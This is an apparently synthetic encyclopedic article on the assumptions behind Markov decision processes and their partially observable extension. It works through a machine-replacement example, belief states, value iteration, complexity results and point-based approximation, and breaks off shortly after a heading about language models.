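# The assumptions of Markov decision processes: a Markov state, stationarity and an agent outside its environment

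## What a Markov decision process assumes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step an agent sees the state of a system, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which may mean giving up some now. Mathematicians and engineers developed the model in the 1950s and early 1960s for problems such as replacing machinery. It is now the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions.

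A Markov decision process makes three assumptions. The state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. The rules that determine the probabilities and rewards never change. The agent is outside the system. It receives states and rewards and sends back actions, and nothing in the system can alter the way it chooses. Few real problems meet all of these conditions exactly, though a modeller can often change whether a problem meets them by describing it differently.

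### The model and its assumptions, stated exactly

A finite MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and three quantities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets the weight of future rewards. A reward n steps away has weight γⁿ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

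A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it may randomise and use the whole history, hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ), so πₜ(a | hₜ) denotes the probability of action a at step t after history hₜ. RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* start from policies of this kind. The generality matters later, because showing that a memoryless policy, which ignores everything before the current state, is the best of all policies is a stronger result than showing it is the best memoryless one.

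The Markov property concerns what the past can add to a prediction. Machado, in *Introduction to RL*, a set of university course slides, writes it out over the whole record of states, actions and rewards:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Given the present state and action, earlier states and actions do not change the probabilities of what happens next. Machado describes the requirement on the state as "only that it has not forgotten anything that would be useful to know". In a card game, a Markov state must record which cards are already gone, since that changes the odds, but it need not reveal the next card. The Markov property therefore constrains the modeller's choice of state more than it constrains the world, and the same card game can be Markov under one description and not under another.

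Stationarity is the requirement that one set of rules holds at every step:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) = P(s′ | s, a) for every t

E(Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) = r(s, a) for every t

Stationarity means that the rules stay fixed over time, even as the state changes. It is separate from the Markov property, and either condition can fail alone. Suppose a machine's chance of wearing out rises a little every year. Its present condition may still contain everything from the past that helps predict its next condition, so the Markov property holds, but stationarity fails because the transition probabilities change over time. A machine whose chance of wearing out depends on its load today and yesterday follows a fixed rule, but it violates the Markov property if the state records only today's load.

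The separate-agent assumption seldom gets a formula of its own, but it is visible in the way the theory computes the probability of a whole run:

Pr(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = μ(s₀) · π₀(a₀ | h₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π₁(a₁ | h₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here μ is the distribution of the starting state. Every factor belongs either to the agent (the π terms) or to the environment (μ and the P terms). The environment affects the agent only through the history that π takes as input, and the agent affects the environment only through the action that enters P. A theorem in the RL Theory notes shows that such a distribution over runs exists for any policy paired with the same MDP, so a modeller can change π without changing P or r. No state of the environment can damage or rewrite π, and computing π takes no time and uses no resources.

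Learning is compatible with this assumption. A program that adjusts its behaviour as rewards come in is mathematically one fixed policy over histories that include those rewards, provided that nothing except the history affects how it adjusts.

### Bellman, Howard and Blackwell

The notion of a state came before the MDP. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, began from a physical system whose condition at any time depends on a set of quantities he called state variables. Three years later, in a paper for the RAND Corporation, Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the recurrence

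fₙ(i) = max over q of { bᵢ(q) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(q) fₙ₋₁(j) }

where fₙ(i) is the best expected return from n more stages starting in state i, q is the decision, bᵢ(q) the immediate return and aᵢⱼ(q) the probability of moving from i to j. The assumptions are all in the notation. The quantities b and a depend on the present state i and not on the route by which the system arrived there, which is the Markov property. They carry no index for the stage, which is stationarity. As for the decision maker, it does not appear at all, except as the instruction to take a maximum. Bellman did not argue for a separate agent, and for the problem he had in mind, the inspection and repair of a machine, there was no reason to.

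Bellman's recurrence has no discount factor, so total return grows without limit as the number of stages, n, increases. He proved that it grows in proportion to n, at a rate equal to the best achievable average return per stage, and that the best decisions settle into a steady-state policy. The proof requires that, whatever the decision, every state can be reached from every other in one step with at least some fixed positive probability. Bellman considered this condition stronger than necessary, since he needed the states to form one interlinked system rather than two unconnected ones.

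Ronald Howard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through the mail-order business, where Sears, Roebuck had to decide which customers should receive catalogues. As Howard (2002) recalled, the model had about 50 states, with one transition each season and a reward equal to the profit from the transition less the cost of the catalogues. The best policy was not the one with the highest immediate return, and the predicted gain in profitability was a few percent, or several million dollars a year. The transition probabilities came from the company's address system. Using them to plan future mailings assumes stationarity, meaning that customers will keep behaving as the records show.

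The calculations ran slowly on vacuum-tube computers, and Howard suspected that there was a more direct way to find the best policy. He developed policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's value and improving the policy, and published it in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (Howard, 1960). He was not aware at the time of Bellman's similar ideas.

The statistician David Blackwell then put the discounted problem into almost its modern form. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962), someone observes the state of a system, say once a day, chooses an action from a finite set, receives an income and watches the system move. Blackwell credited Howard with solving this case and went on to the harder one without discounting. He later studied whether memory is useful, in papers whose abstracts are in Celebratio, an online collection on the work of mathematicians.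 In a 1964 paper he considered someone who observes a pair (x, y) and then picks an action whose payoff depends only on y. If the pair comes from a known probability distribution, there is no benefit in letting the choice depend on x as well. If x is the past and y is the present state, this result is the case for ignoring the past. In 1970 he proved that if a dynamic programming problem has an optimal policy, it has one that is stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state and not on the date.

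### The Bellman equation and what follows from it

Write V(s) for the optimal value function, the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }, for every state s,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. With n states this gives n equations in n unknowns, and the maximum makes them nonlinear.

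These equations have exactly one solution because of discounting. Value iteration, the method Howard used for Sears, starts with any guess at the values and puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most γd, because neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can widen the gap, and the discount factor γ then shrinks it. With repetition, all guesses converge to the same answer.

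The RL Theory notes then show that, for any policy that uses history and any starting state, some policy without memory has the same expected discounted reward. For a given policy and starting state, ν(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's expected discounted reward is the sum of r(s, a) ν(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same totals ν(s, a) have the same expected discounted reward. The policy without memory takes action a in state s with probability equal to a's share of the original policy's total for s. A short calculation, which uses the Markov property and stationarity, shows that this policy produces the same totals as the original.

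Randomising does not help either. The expected return from a random choice among actions is a weighted average of their expected returns, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. With finitely many actions, some action attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, and a policy that always picks such an action is optimal from every starting state. In *Statistical RL*, Jamieson states as a theorem that there is an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic.

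The Bellman equation relies on all three assumptions. If the Markov property failed, the bracketed expression would depend on the history as well as on s. Without stationarity, it would also depend on time, and the best action in a given state could change over time. Taking the maximum requires the separate-agent assumption, under which the agent may take any available action in any state and can switch policies without changing P or r.

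With two possible actions in each of 50 states, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) deterministic stationary policies, too many to compare one by one. Given V, picking the best action in all 50 states takes only a few thousand multiplications. There are also guarantees for learners. *Beyond the Markov Property* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) points to algorithms from the early 2000s that provably learn to act near-optimally in an MDP by interacting with it.

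The policy need never change, but only because the process never ends, so the future from a given state looks the same at every step. He and Cevher (2023) point out in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* that if the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the best policy may depend on how many remain.

### A machine whose condition is visible

A small example adapted from Bellman's machine illustrates the method. The machine is either good or worn, and the operator can see which. It makes one item per step, worth 1 if sound and 0 if defective. An item is defective with probability 0.1 when the machine is good and 0.6 when it is worn. After each item, a good machine becomes worn with probability 0.1, and a worn machine stays worn. Before making an item, the operator may pay 0.35 to replace the machine with a good one, which then makes that item. The discount factor is 0.9.

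The expected reward for keeping is 0.9 with a good machine and 0.4 with a worn one. Replacing yields 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55 in either state. Write G and W for the optimal values of the good and the worn state. The Bellman equation becomes

G = max { 0.9 + 0.9(0.9G + 0.1W), 0.55 + 0.9(0.9G + 0.1W) }

W = max { 0.4 + 0.9W, 0.55 + 0.9(0.9G + 0.1W) }

with keeping on the left of each bracket and replacing on the right. In the good state the two options lead to the same future and keeping is cheaper by 0.35, so the operator never replaces a good machine. For the worn state, suppose that replacing is best. Then W = G − 0.35, since replacing buys the good state's prospects for 0.35. Substituting this into the first equation gives

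G = 0.9 + 0.81G + 0.09(G − 0.35) = 0.8685 + 0.9G

and so G = 8.685 and W = 8.335. The supposition still needs checking. Keeping a worn machine for one more item and then acting optimally is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 8.335, or about 7.90, which is less than 8.335. Replacing when worn is therefore optimal.

Howard's policy iteration reaches the same place from a bad start. Suppose that the operator never replaces. A worn machine then earns 0.4 for ever, which is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4, and a good one is worth 6.632. Against these values, replacing a worn machine would bring 6.632 − 0.35 = 6.282 in place of 4, so the operator switches to replacing when worn. The values of the new policy are 8.685 and 8.335, no further change improves on them, and the method stops after one improvement. With only two states it is also possible to list every deterministic stationary policy:

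| Policy | Value from good | Value from worn |
|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 6.632 | 4.000 |
| Replace when worn | 8.685 | 8.335 |
| Replace before every item | 5.500 | 5.500 |
| Replace only when good | 4.789 | 4.000 |

Replacing when worn is the best policy in both columns. By the theorem, no policy based on item counts, past defects or coin tosses can do better.

At a price of 0.35, replacing the worn machine pays for itself on the next item, which brings 0.55 with replacement and 0.4 without. At a price of 0.6, the next item brings 0.3 with replacement and 0.4 without. Replacing is still optimal in the endless problem, where the good state has a value of 8.46 and the worn state 7.86, because the good machine is likely to last. But an operator who knows that the next item is the last should keep the worn machine, and one with two or more items to go should replace it. This illustrates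 He and Cevher's point that the best action in the worn state depends on the number of items left, even though nothing about the machine has changed. In the endless problem, never replacing becomes the best policy only when the price passes about 2.63.

### Where the agent ends

The formulas do not specify which parts of the world belong to the agent and which to the environment. The division seems obvious for a factory operator and a machine, but less so for a robot, which carries its own motors, sensors and battery. The convention in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which Machado quotes for students, places the boundary where the agent's absolute control ends, so anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment. A robot's motors therefore belong to the environment of the program that steers it, and a person's muscles belong to the environment of whatever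 in the person makes the decisions. An agent may understand much or even all of its environment without having absolute control over it, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and still be unable to solve it.

The same convention places the computation of the reward outside the agent. An animal or a robot presumably computes its rewards inside its own body, but the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its reward at will would have no task left. In the machine example, the environment includes both the inspection that sorts sound items from defective ones and the ledger that credits 1 for each sound item. The operator can raise the total only by making better items. The model assumes this restriction, but the assumption does not by itself stop a real agent from altering the ledger.

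The convention also leaves open where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose that a camera watches the machine and software turns each picture into the word "good" or "worn". If the software belongs to the environment, there are two states and the value function has two entries. If it belongs to the agent, the states are pictures and the value function has an entry for each possible picture, though the factory runs exactly as before. Jiang (2019) observed in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that value functions are therefore not uniquely defined once a learner approximates them, and that the same theoretical analysis can yield different guarantees for equivalent descriptions of one problem. In response, Jiang analyzed a representative algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, in a way that does not depend on where the boundary lies. The separate-agent assumption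 is harder to avoid, since it requires that there be some boundary for which nothing in the environment can alter how the agent chooses.

The usual reply to the objection that a problem is not Markov, or not stationary, is to add whatever is missing to the state, which is called state enlargement. The University of Washington's *Markov Decision Problems* gives an example from classical mechanics, where a moving body's position is not enough to predict where it will be next, but its position and momentum together are, given the forces on it. Bellman did the same in 1957. The chance of failure in his machine depended on its age, so he let the state record, for each possible source of trouble, how many items the machine had made since that source was last inspected. If the machine's condition is hidden, the state can be a probability distribution over conditions, and if the rules drift, the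 state can include the time. In the extreme, the state can be the whole history, and the Markov property then holds trivially. Because enlargement is almost always possible, proposing it settles little until someone has worked out how much harder the problem becomes. Ten sources of trouble with a hundred possible counts each already make 10²⁰ states, and an agent whose state is its whole history never visits the same state twice, so it cannot learn from having been there before. University of Edinburgh course slides class the design of compact Markov states as "engineering work". Enlargement also cannot remove the separate-agent assumption. A modeller can move the agent's memory, its hardware or even other agents into the state, but whatever is in the state is by definition part of the environment, and something must remain outside it to choose actions.

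## Controlling a machine whose condition is hidden, from Åström to Sondik

Suppose that the operator can no longer see whether the machine is good or worn. The only evidence is the items it makes, which is ambiguous because a machine in either condition makes both sound and defective items. As before, the defect rate is 0.1 for a good machine and 0.6 for a worn one, the chance of wear after each item is 0.1, and a replacement costs 0.35. The machine's condition still follows a Markov process with fixed rules, but the operator's observations do not.

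### Two histories that end the same way

Let w be the probability that the machine is worn when it makes the next item, and suppose that w = 0.1 at the start. The next item is then defective with probability 0.1(1 − w) + 0.6w, which is 0.1 + 0.5w. Once the item is out, Bayes' rule gives the probability u that the machine was worn when it made it:

after a sound item, u = 0.4w / (0.9 − 0.5w)

after a defective item, u = 0.6w / (0.1 + 0.5w)

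The machine may also have worn out since, so the new value of w is u + 0.1(1 − u).

For the history (sound, defective), the sound item gives u = 0.04/0.85 = 0.047 and, allowing for wear, w = 0.142. The defective item then gives u = 0.0854/0.1712 = 0.499 and w = 0.549. The third item is therefore defective with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.549, or about 0.37.

If the first two items are both defective, the first gives u = 0.06/0.15 = 0.4 and w = 0.46, and the second gives u = 0.276/0.33 = 0.836 and w = 0.853. The third item is then defective with probability about 0.53.

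Both histories end with a defective item, so the two probabilities would be equal if the last observation were a Markov state. Remembering the last two items is not enough either. The next item is defective with probability 0.55 after (sound, defective, defective) and 0.59 after three defective items. The gap has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.04, so a longer memory brings the observations closer to being Markov but does not make them Markov.

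The difference can change what the operator should do. Suppose that only one item remains to be made. Running on yields 0.9 − 0.5w and replacing yields 0.55, so the operator should replace when w exceeds 0.7. Running on yields 0.63 after (sound, defective), which is better than replacing, but only 0.47 after (defective, defective), which is worse. The operator needs to know the probability that the machine is worn, because "worn" is the more likely condition in both cases and acting on the most likely condition alone would lead to the same action in both.

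### The belief state

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds to an ordinary MDP a finite set of observations and a function O(o | s, a), the probability of observing o when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent never receives s itself. What it can compute is its belief state b, where b(s) is the probability that the hidden state is s, given everything the agent has done and observed. For the machine, b is just the pair (1 − w, w). After action a and observation o, the new belief is

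b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) O(o | s, a) P(s′ | s, a) / Σₛ b(s) O(o | s, a)

The numerator sums the probabilities of every way of producing o and then arriving in s′. The denominator is the total probability of o, and it makes the new beliefs sum to 1. This formula is the general form of the machine calculation. In some versions of the model, the system moves before it produces the observation, which changes the formula slightly, but *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) treats the two conventions as equivalent.

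The central theorem has two parts. The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that two histories with the same belief state give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next, whatever actions follow. And the sequence of belief states is itself a Markov process. Monahan states this second part as follows, for any set B of belief states:

Pr(bₜ₊₁ ∈ B | b₀, …, bₜ, aₜ) = Pr(bₜ₊₁ ∈ B | bₜ, aₜ)

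This follows from the update formula. The chance of each observation depends only on the current belief and the action, and those two together with the observation completely determine the new belief.

So a POMDP is an MDP after all, with belief states as its states. The reward for taking action a in belief b is the average Σₛ b(s) r(s, a), and the Bellman equation becomes

V(b) = max over a of { Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) }

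where b′ is the belief that follows from b, a and o. The agent can discard its history and keep one probability for each hidden state. This is state enlargement of an economical kind, since the belief has the same length after a million items as after two.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra introduced much of this theory to artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). They emphasise that the equation needs no separate rule for gathering information. In their best-known example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the right door brings a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. Listening brings a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. The best policy in the long run is to listen until the tiger has sounded from one side two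 more times than from the other, then open the opposite door. Listening changes nothing in the world, but it is worth the penalty because it can change the agent's belief to one where a better action is available. In the machine example, replacement both improves the machine and reveals its condition to the operator.

### The theory before Sondik

Monahan credits the first work on controlling random processes with incomplete state information to two Soviet mathematicians, Albert Shiryaev and Eugene Dynkin. Drake developed the first explicit POMDP in 1962. Striebel proved that the belief state is sufficient for a wide class of control problems, and at about the same time Aoki and Åström, a Swedish control engineer, formulated finite-horizon versions. Later authors often cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) for the idea that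 a belief can replace the whole history. A four-page sequel, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information II* (Åström, 1969), addressed the convexity of the loss function. *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information to a problem with complete information* (Yuškevič, 1976) extended the reduction well beyond finite sets, to very general spaces of states and actions, provided that the controller knows the initial distribution.

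The reduction did not provide a way to compute a policy. In *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, a survey for control engineers, Åström (1975) called the probability distribution over states the "hyperstate" and blamed it for the approach's failure in practice. If the hidden state is a point in three-dimensional space, the value function has to assign a number to every probability distribution over that space, and even storing such a function is a serious problem. Åström wrote that the intense interest of the 1960s had ended in despair and that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem by these methods.

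He was writing mainly about hidden states that vary continuously. When the number of hidden states is finite, a belief is a short list of numbers, though it can still take infinitely many values. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) found a property of the value function for this case that lets a computer store it exactly. They too illustrated the method with machine maintenance.

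### Why the value function is made of straight pieces

With one item left, the reward for keeping the machine is 0.9 − 0.5w, which falls in a straight line as w rises, and the reward for replacing it is 0.55 for every w. The value function is the higher of the two at each w, so it falls until w = 0.7 and is flat from there on.

With two items left, a plan consists of a first action, an action to take if the first item is sound and another to take if it is defective. There are eight such plans. Each has one expected value if the machine is good at the start and another if it is worn. One plan is to keep the machine now and replace it only if the first item is defective. If the machine is good, the first item brings 0.9. With probability 0.9 that item is sound, and keeping the machine for the second is then worth 0.85, allowing for wear. With probability 0.1 it is defective, and replacing the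 machine is worth 0.55. The total is 0.9 + 0.9(0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55) = 1.638.

| First action | If the item is sound | If it is defective | Value if good | Value if worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | Keep | 1.665 | 0.760 |
| Keep | Keep | Replace | 1.638 | 0.841 |
| Keep | Replace | Keep | 1.422 | 0.814 |
| Keep | Replace | Replace | 1.395 | 0.895 |
| Replace | Keep | Keep | 1.315 | 1.315 |
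| Replace | Keep | Replace | 1.288 | 1.288 |
| Replace | Replace | Keep | 1.072 | 1.072 |
| Replace | Replace | Replace | 1.045 | 1.045 |

The operator does not know the condition, so the value of a plan at belief w is the average of its entries in the last two columns, weighted by 1 − w and w, which is again a straight line in w. The optimal value at each w is the highest of the eight lines. The highest of several straight lines is always piecewise linear and convex, meaning it consists of straight segments and never bends downwards.

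The same holds for any number of hidden states and steps. Write each plan as a vector α, with one entry α(s) for its value from each hidden state. Suppose that with n − 1 steps left the value function is the maximum of Σₛ b(s) α(s) over a finite set of vectors. To plan for n steps, choose an action a and, for each observation o, one of the old vectors, αₒ, to follow if o occurs. The new vector is

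α(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σₒ O(o | s, a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) αₒ(s′)

Bayes' rule puts Pr(o | b, a) in the denominator of the new belief, which could otherwise make the candidates nonlinear in b. But the Bellman equation multiplies the value of that belief by the same probability, and the two cancel. Every candidate is therefore linear in b, and the new value function, like the old one, is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions.

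Many of the candidates are useless. In the table, keeping the machine only after a defective item (the third row) is worse than keeping it only after a sound one (the second), whatever the machine's condition. The last three rows are likewise worse than the fifth in both columns. No single plan beats the fourth row in both columns, but at every value of w some other plan does better, so the planner can drop it too. Monahan gives the general test as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For each vector, the program finds the belief at which that vector comes closest to the best of the vectors. If the vector falls short even there, the planner drops it.

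With two items left, three of the eight plans are each best for some values of w. The operator should keep the machine for both items when w is below 0.25, keep it but replace it if the first item is defective when w is between 0.25 and 0.41, and replace it at once when w is higher. The threshold for immediate replacement is lower than the 0.7 that applied with one item left because the price of a new machine is now spread over two items.

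Smallwood and Sondik's algorithm was more elaborate than this enumeration, since it looked for the linear pieces one region at a time. *A corrected and improved computational scheme for finite horizon partially observable Markov decision processes* (1991) corrected it nearly two decades later. Kaelbling and colleagues observed that the algorithm also seemed to run more slowly than simple enumeration on problems with few states. Smallwood and Sondik's lasting contribution was the discovery that a finite list of vectors represents the value function exactly.

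Convexity also means that free information can never lower what the operator expects to earn. A new observation replaces the present belief with one of several possible beliefs whose average is the present one, and on a convex function the average of the values is at least the value of the average. Convexity also helps explain a result by Ross, which Monahan describes. In Ross's model the operator learns nothing from ordinary production but can pay for an inspection that reveals the machine's condition. As the probability of a bad machine rises, the best action can change from doing nothing to inspecting, back to doing nothing, and then to replacing. The operator knows the condition after an inspection, so the value of inspecting is a straight line in the probability. The value of doing nothing is a convex curve, which can lie above a line at both ends and below it in the middle.

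The best policy can be even stranger when tests are unreliable. Monahan studied a problem in which someone decides when to stop a process and take its current reward, and can buy imperfect information first. The best policy could divide the range of beliefs into six intervals, alternating between continuing and testing from one interval to the next until the last, where it stopped. When states were visible, economists and engineers often proved that a simple threshold rule was optimal and searched only among such rules, but those proofs usually fail when the state is hidden.

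### A process without an end

Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, studied the discounted problem with no last step. The value function is still convex, but it may have infinitely many pieces, so a finite list of vectors may not be enough to represent it. Sondik adapted Howard's policy iteration and identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, whose value functions have finitely many pieces. These policies can be used to approximate the others.

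The machine is one of the easy cases. For an endless run of items, the value function has three pieces, and the best policy is to replace the machine when w exceeds about 0.37. A new machine starts at w = 0, and after its first item w is 0.1 whether or not that item was sound. A run of sound items then raises w to at most 0.18, because the evidence of good condition balances the possible wear. A defective item after the first raises it to at least 0.46. The operator can therefore follow the optimal policy without computing w, by replacing the machine after any defective item except its first. This requires remembering only whether the item just made was the machine's first, not the entire history.

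In *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hansen built a general method on such rules. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states, each with an action and a next memory state for every observation. Solving a set of linear equations gives the controller's value, a far simpler step than evaluation in Sondik's algorithm. Each round of improvement changes or adds memory states, and finitely many rounds bring the controller as close to optimal as the user wishes. On ten test problems, the method reached a given accuracy on average 40 to 50 times faster than value iteration. The controllers ranged from a few memory states to several hundred.

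It can be hard to predict how much memory a problem needs. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the reliability of listening for the tiger from 0.85 to 0.65, the agent had to hear it five more times on one side than on the other before opening a door, up from two. They note that a limit on the size of the best controller can't be worked out in advance from the size of the problem.

### What it costs to hide the state

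The first effect of hiding the machine's condition is a lower reward. With w = 0.1 at the start, an operator who sees the condition before each item can expect a total discounted reward of 8.65. An operator who sees only the items can expect at most 7.89, whatever algorithm is used, because the items don't fully reveal the condition. The difference of 0.76 is equivalent to 0.076 per item, which is the most the operator should pay for a sensor that always reveals the condition.

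Computation is the larger difficulty for anything bigger than this machine. Even two hidden states produce a continuum of beliefs, and with n hidden states a belief has n − 1 independent coordinates. The number of vectors can also grow very quickly. If there are |Γ| vectors for one horizon, the next has up to |A| × |Γ|^|O| candidates, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations. Without pruning, the machine has 2 plans for one item, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Pruning leaves only five vectors for three items, but a reduction this large is not guaranteed in general.

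The difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partially observed states over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, although polynomial time is enough for planning when the states are visible.

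Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, most likely no controller can carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it runs. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the problem of finding the best policy with a short description in a lower complexity class than PSPACE, but one that is still far beyond known efficient methods. Even calculating the expected reward of a given policy of this kind is hard.

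In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved a stronger negative result for processes that never end. No algorithm can take an arbitrary POMDP and a number and always determine whether some policy earns more than that number. The proof starts from probabilistic automata, simple machines that change state at random as they read a string of letters. It was already known that no algorithm can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. An agent with no useful observations faces the same problem, because it can only choose a sequence of actions in advance, and those actions correspond to the letters.

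This result covers discounted rewards, even though a planner can approximate the discounted optimum as closely as it likes. Rewards far in the future count for almost nothing, so a long enough finite horizon gives nearly the right value. For the machine, 65 items are enough to come within 0.01. A sufficiently fine approximation will show whether the best achievable reward is above or below the given number, unless the two are exactly equal, in which case no approximation settles the question. For most engineering purposes that exact comparison does not matter, and the PSPACE result is the more serious obstacle. Without discounting, even approximating the optimum is undecidable when the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest total cost and some costs can be negative.

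### Planning for the beliefs that occur

Hansen reported in the late 1990s that exact updates were not feasible for problems with more than about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations. The problem of navigating a robot around an office building easily exceeds that limit. Tracking the belief was rarely the bottleneck. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, point to robots that updated beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact planning appeared infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

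They distinguish two sources of difficulty. The belief gains dimensions as hidden states are added, and the number of histories to plan for grows exponentially with the horizon. Either alone can make a problem intractable. The belief for the two-state machine with its two billion plans has only one dimension, so the difficulty there comes entirely from the number of histories.

Their method, point-based value iteration, deals with the number of histories by planning for a finite set of beliefs instead of every possible one. It keeps at most one vector for each belief in the set. To update the vector at belief b, the planner goes through the actions and, for each observation that might follow, computes the next belief and picks the stored vector with the highest value there. It combines these choices into one new vector per action and keeps the one with the highest value at b. Because the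 choice for each observation is separate, the work grows linearly with the number of observations, whereas the work of full enumeration grows exponentially. Each vector also gives a value at neighbouring beliefs, including those outside the set.

This can lose so little because some beliefs never arise. For the machine, under the optimal policy and starting from w = 0.1, the belief never falls between 0.18 and 0.46, so a planner doesn't need to be accurate there. The hard part is finding out which beliefs matter before knowing the policy, and Pineau and colleagues compared several ways of doing it. They found that spreading the points out helps, and proved a bound on the error that a given set of points can cause. The planner alternates between adding points and improving values, so it can stop at any time with a usable policy.

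They used this method to handle problems with on the order of a thousand states, about ten times as many as more traditional techniques had solved. In one of these problems, a simulated robot searched for a missing person. In some problems, the method performed well with fewer belief points than states. The complexity results still hold because they concern the hardest problems of a given size, whereas a robot in a building may visit only a small and orderly part of the space of beliefs.

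An older shortcut is to limit the agent's memory to the most recent observations and actions. Monahan attributes the idea to Drake and describes Platzman's later algorithm for it, which has bounds on the loss. When the machine is used indefinitely, a policy based only on the last item does almost as well as the best one. Replacing after every defective item, even if the machine is new, earns 7.86 from the same start, compared with 7.89 for the best policy. Such a short memory would reduce earnings far more where reliable evidence arrives slowly, as when listening for the tiger is only 65% accurate.

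### What the operator must still know

The belief state restores the Markov property but leaves the other assumptions in place. It also requires a model, which an ordinary learner in an MDP can do without. Monahan states that a POMDP treats all elements of the decision process as known except the current hidden state. Before the first item appears, the operator must know the defect rates, the wear rate and the initial probability that the machine is worn. A policy can instead learn from experience what to remember, without a model, but then its memory is not guaranteed to be sufficient.

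The probabilities must also stay the same. Suppose that a change of raw material triples the wear rate, from 0.1 to 0.3, and nobody tells the operator. After a long run of sound items, the operator will still calculate w as 0.18, when the correct figure is 0.54. Bayes' rule gives correct beliefs only from a correct model, and the operator cannot tell from the arithmetic that the model is wrong.

Enlarging the state can also address this, by treating the wear rate as a second hidden quantity that the operator infers from the items along with the machine's condition. Åström considered this approach for unknown parameters in control systems. Constant parameters become extra hidden states that never change. Drifting parameters can be included too, but only if the statistical law of the drift is known, which he thought unrealistic in practice. The method therefore still assumes fixed and known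 rules, but for how the wear rate changes rather than for the wear rate itself. Each added quantity also makes the belief larger, and the methods of the 1960s had already failed because of dimensionality.

Finally, the controller remains outside the system. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the MDP over beliefs seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state, because the reward is an average weighted by the agent's own beliefs. They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, so the beliefs match the true probabilities and the expected reward is real. That answer requires that neither the agent's actions nor the environment can alter the part of the agent that computes beliefs. The operator can replace the machine but cannot adjust the formula for w, and no fault in the factory can corrupt it. In the model, the calculation also takes no time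 and draws no power from the production line, even when finding the best policy would take longer than the machine will last.

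## Language models that take the whole transcript as their state

The operator of the hidden machine could compress the past into one number because they knew the defect and wear rates. An agent without such a model needs some other way to decide what to remember, and it can earn much less reward if it remembers nothing. Suppose an agent must push a lever left and right in turn, starting with left. A correct push earns 1 and makes the other direction correct. A wrong push loses 1 and changes nothing. The lever looks the same at every step, so the agent can't tell from the current observation which direction is correct.

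With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that remembers only its last push earns 1 on every push, for a total of 10. An agent that always pushes left earns 1 and then loses 1 on every later push, for a total of −8. Tossing a fair coin earns 0 on average, and no other fixed probability of pushing left brings the total above about 0.03. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent with memory earns 100, while the best agent without memory still earns almost nothing. The gap grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

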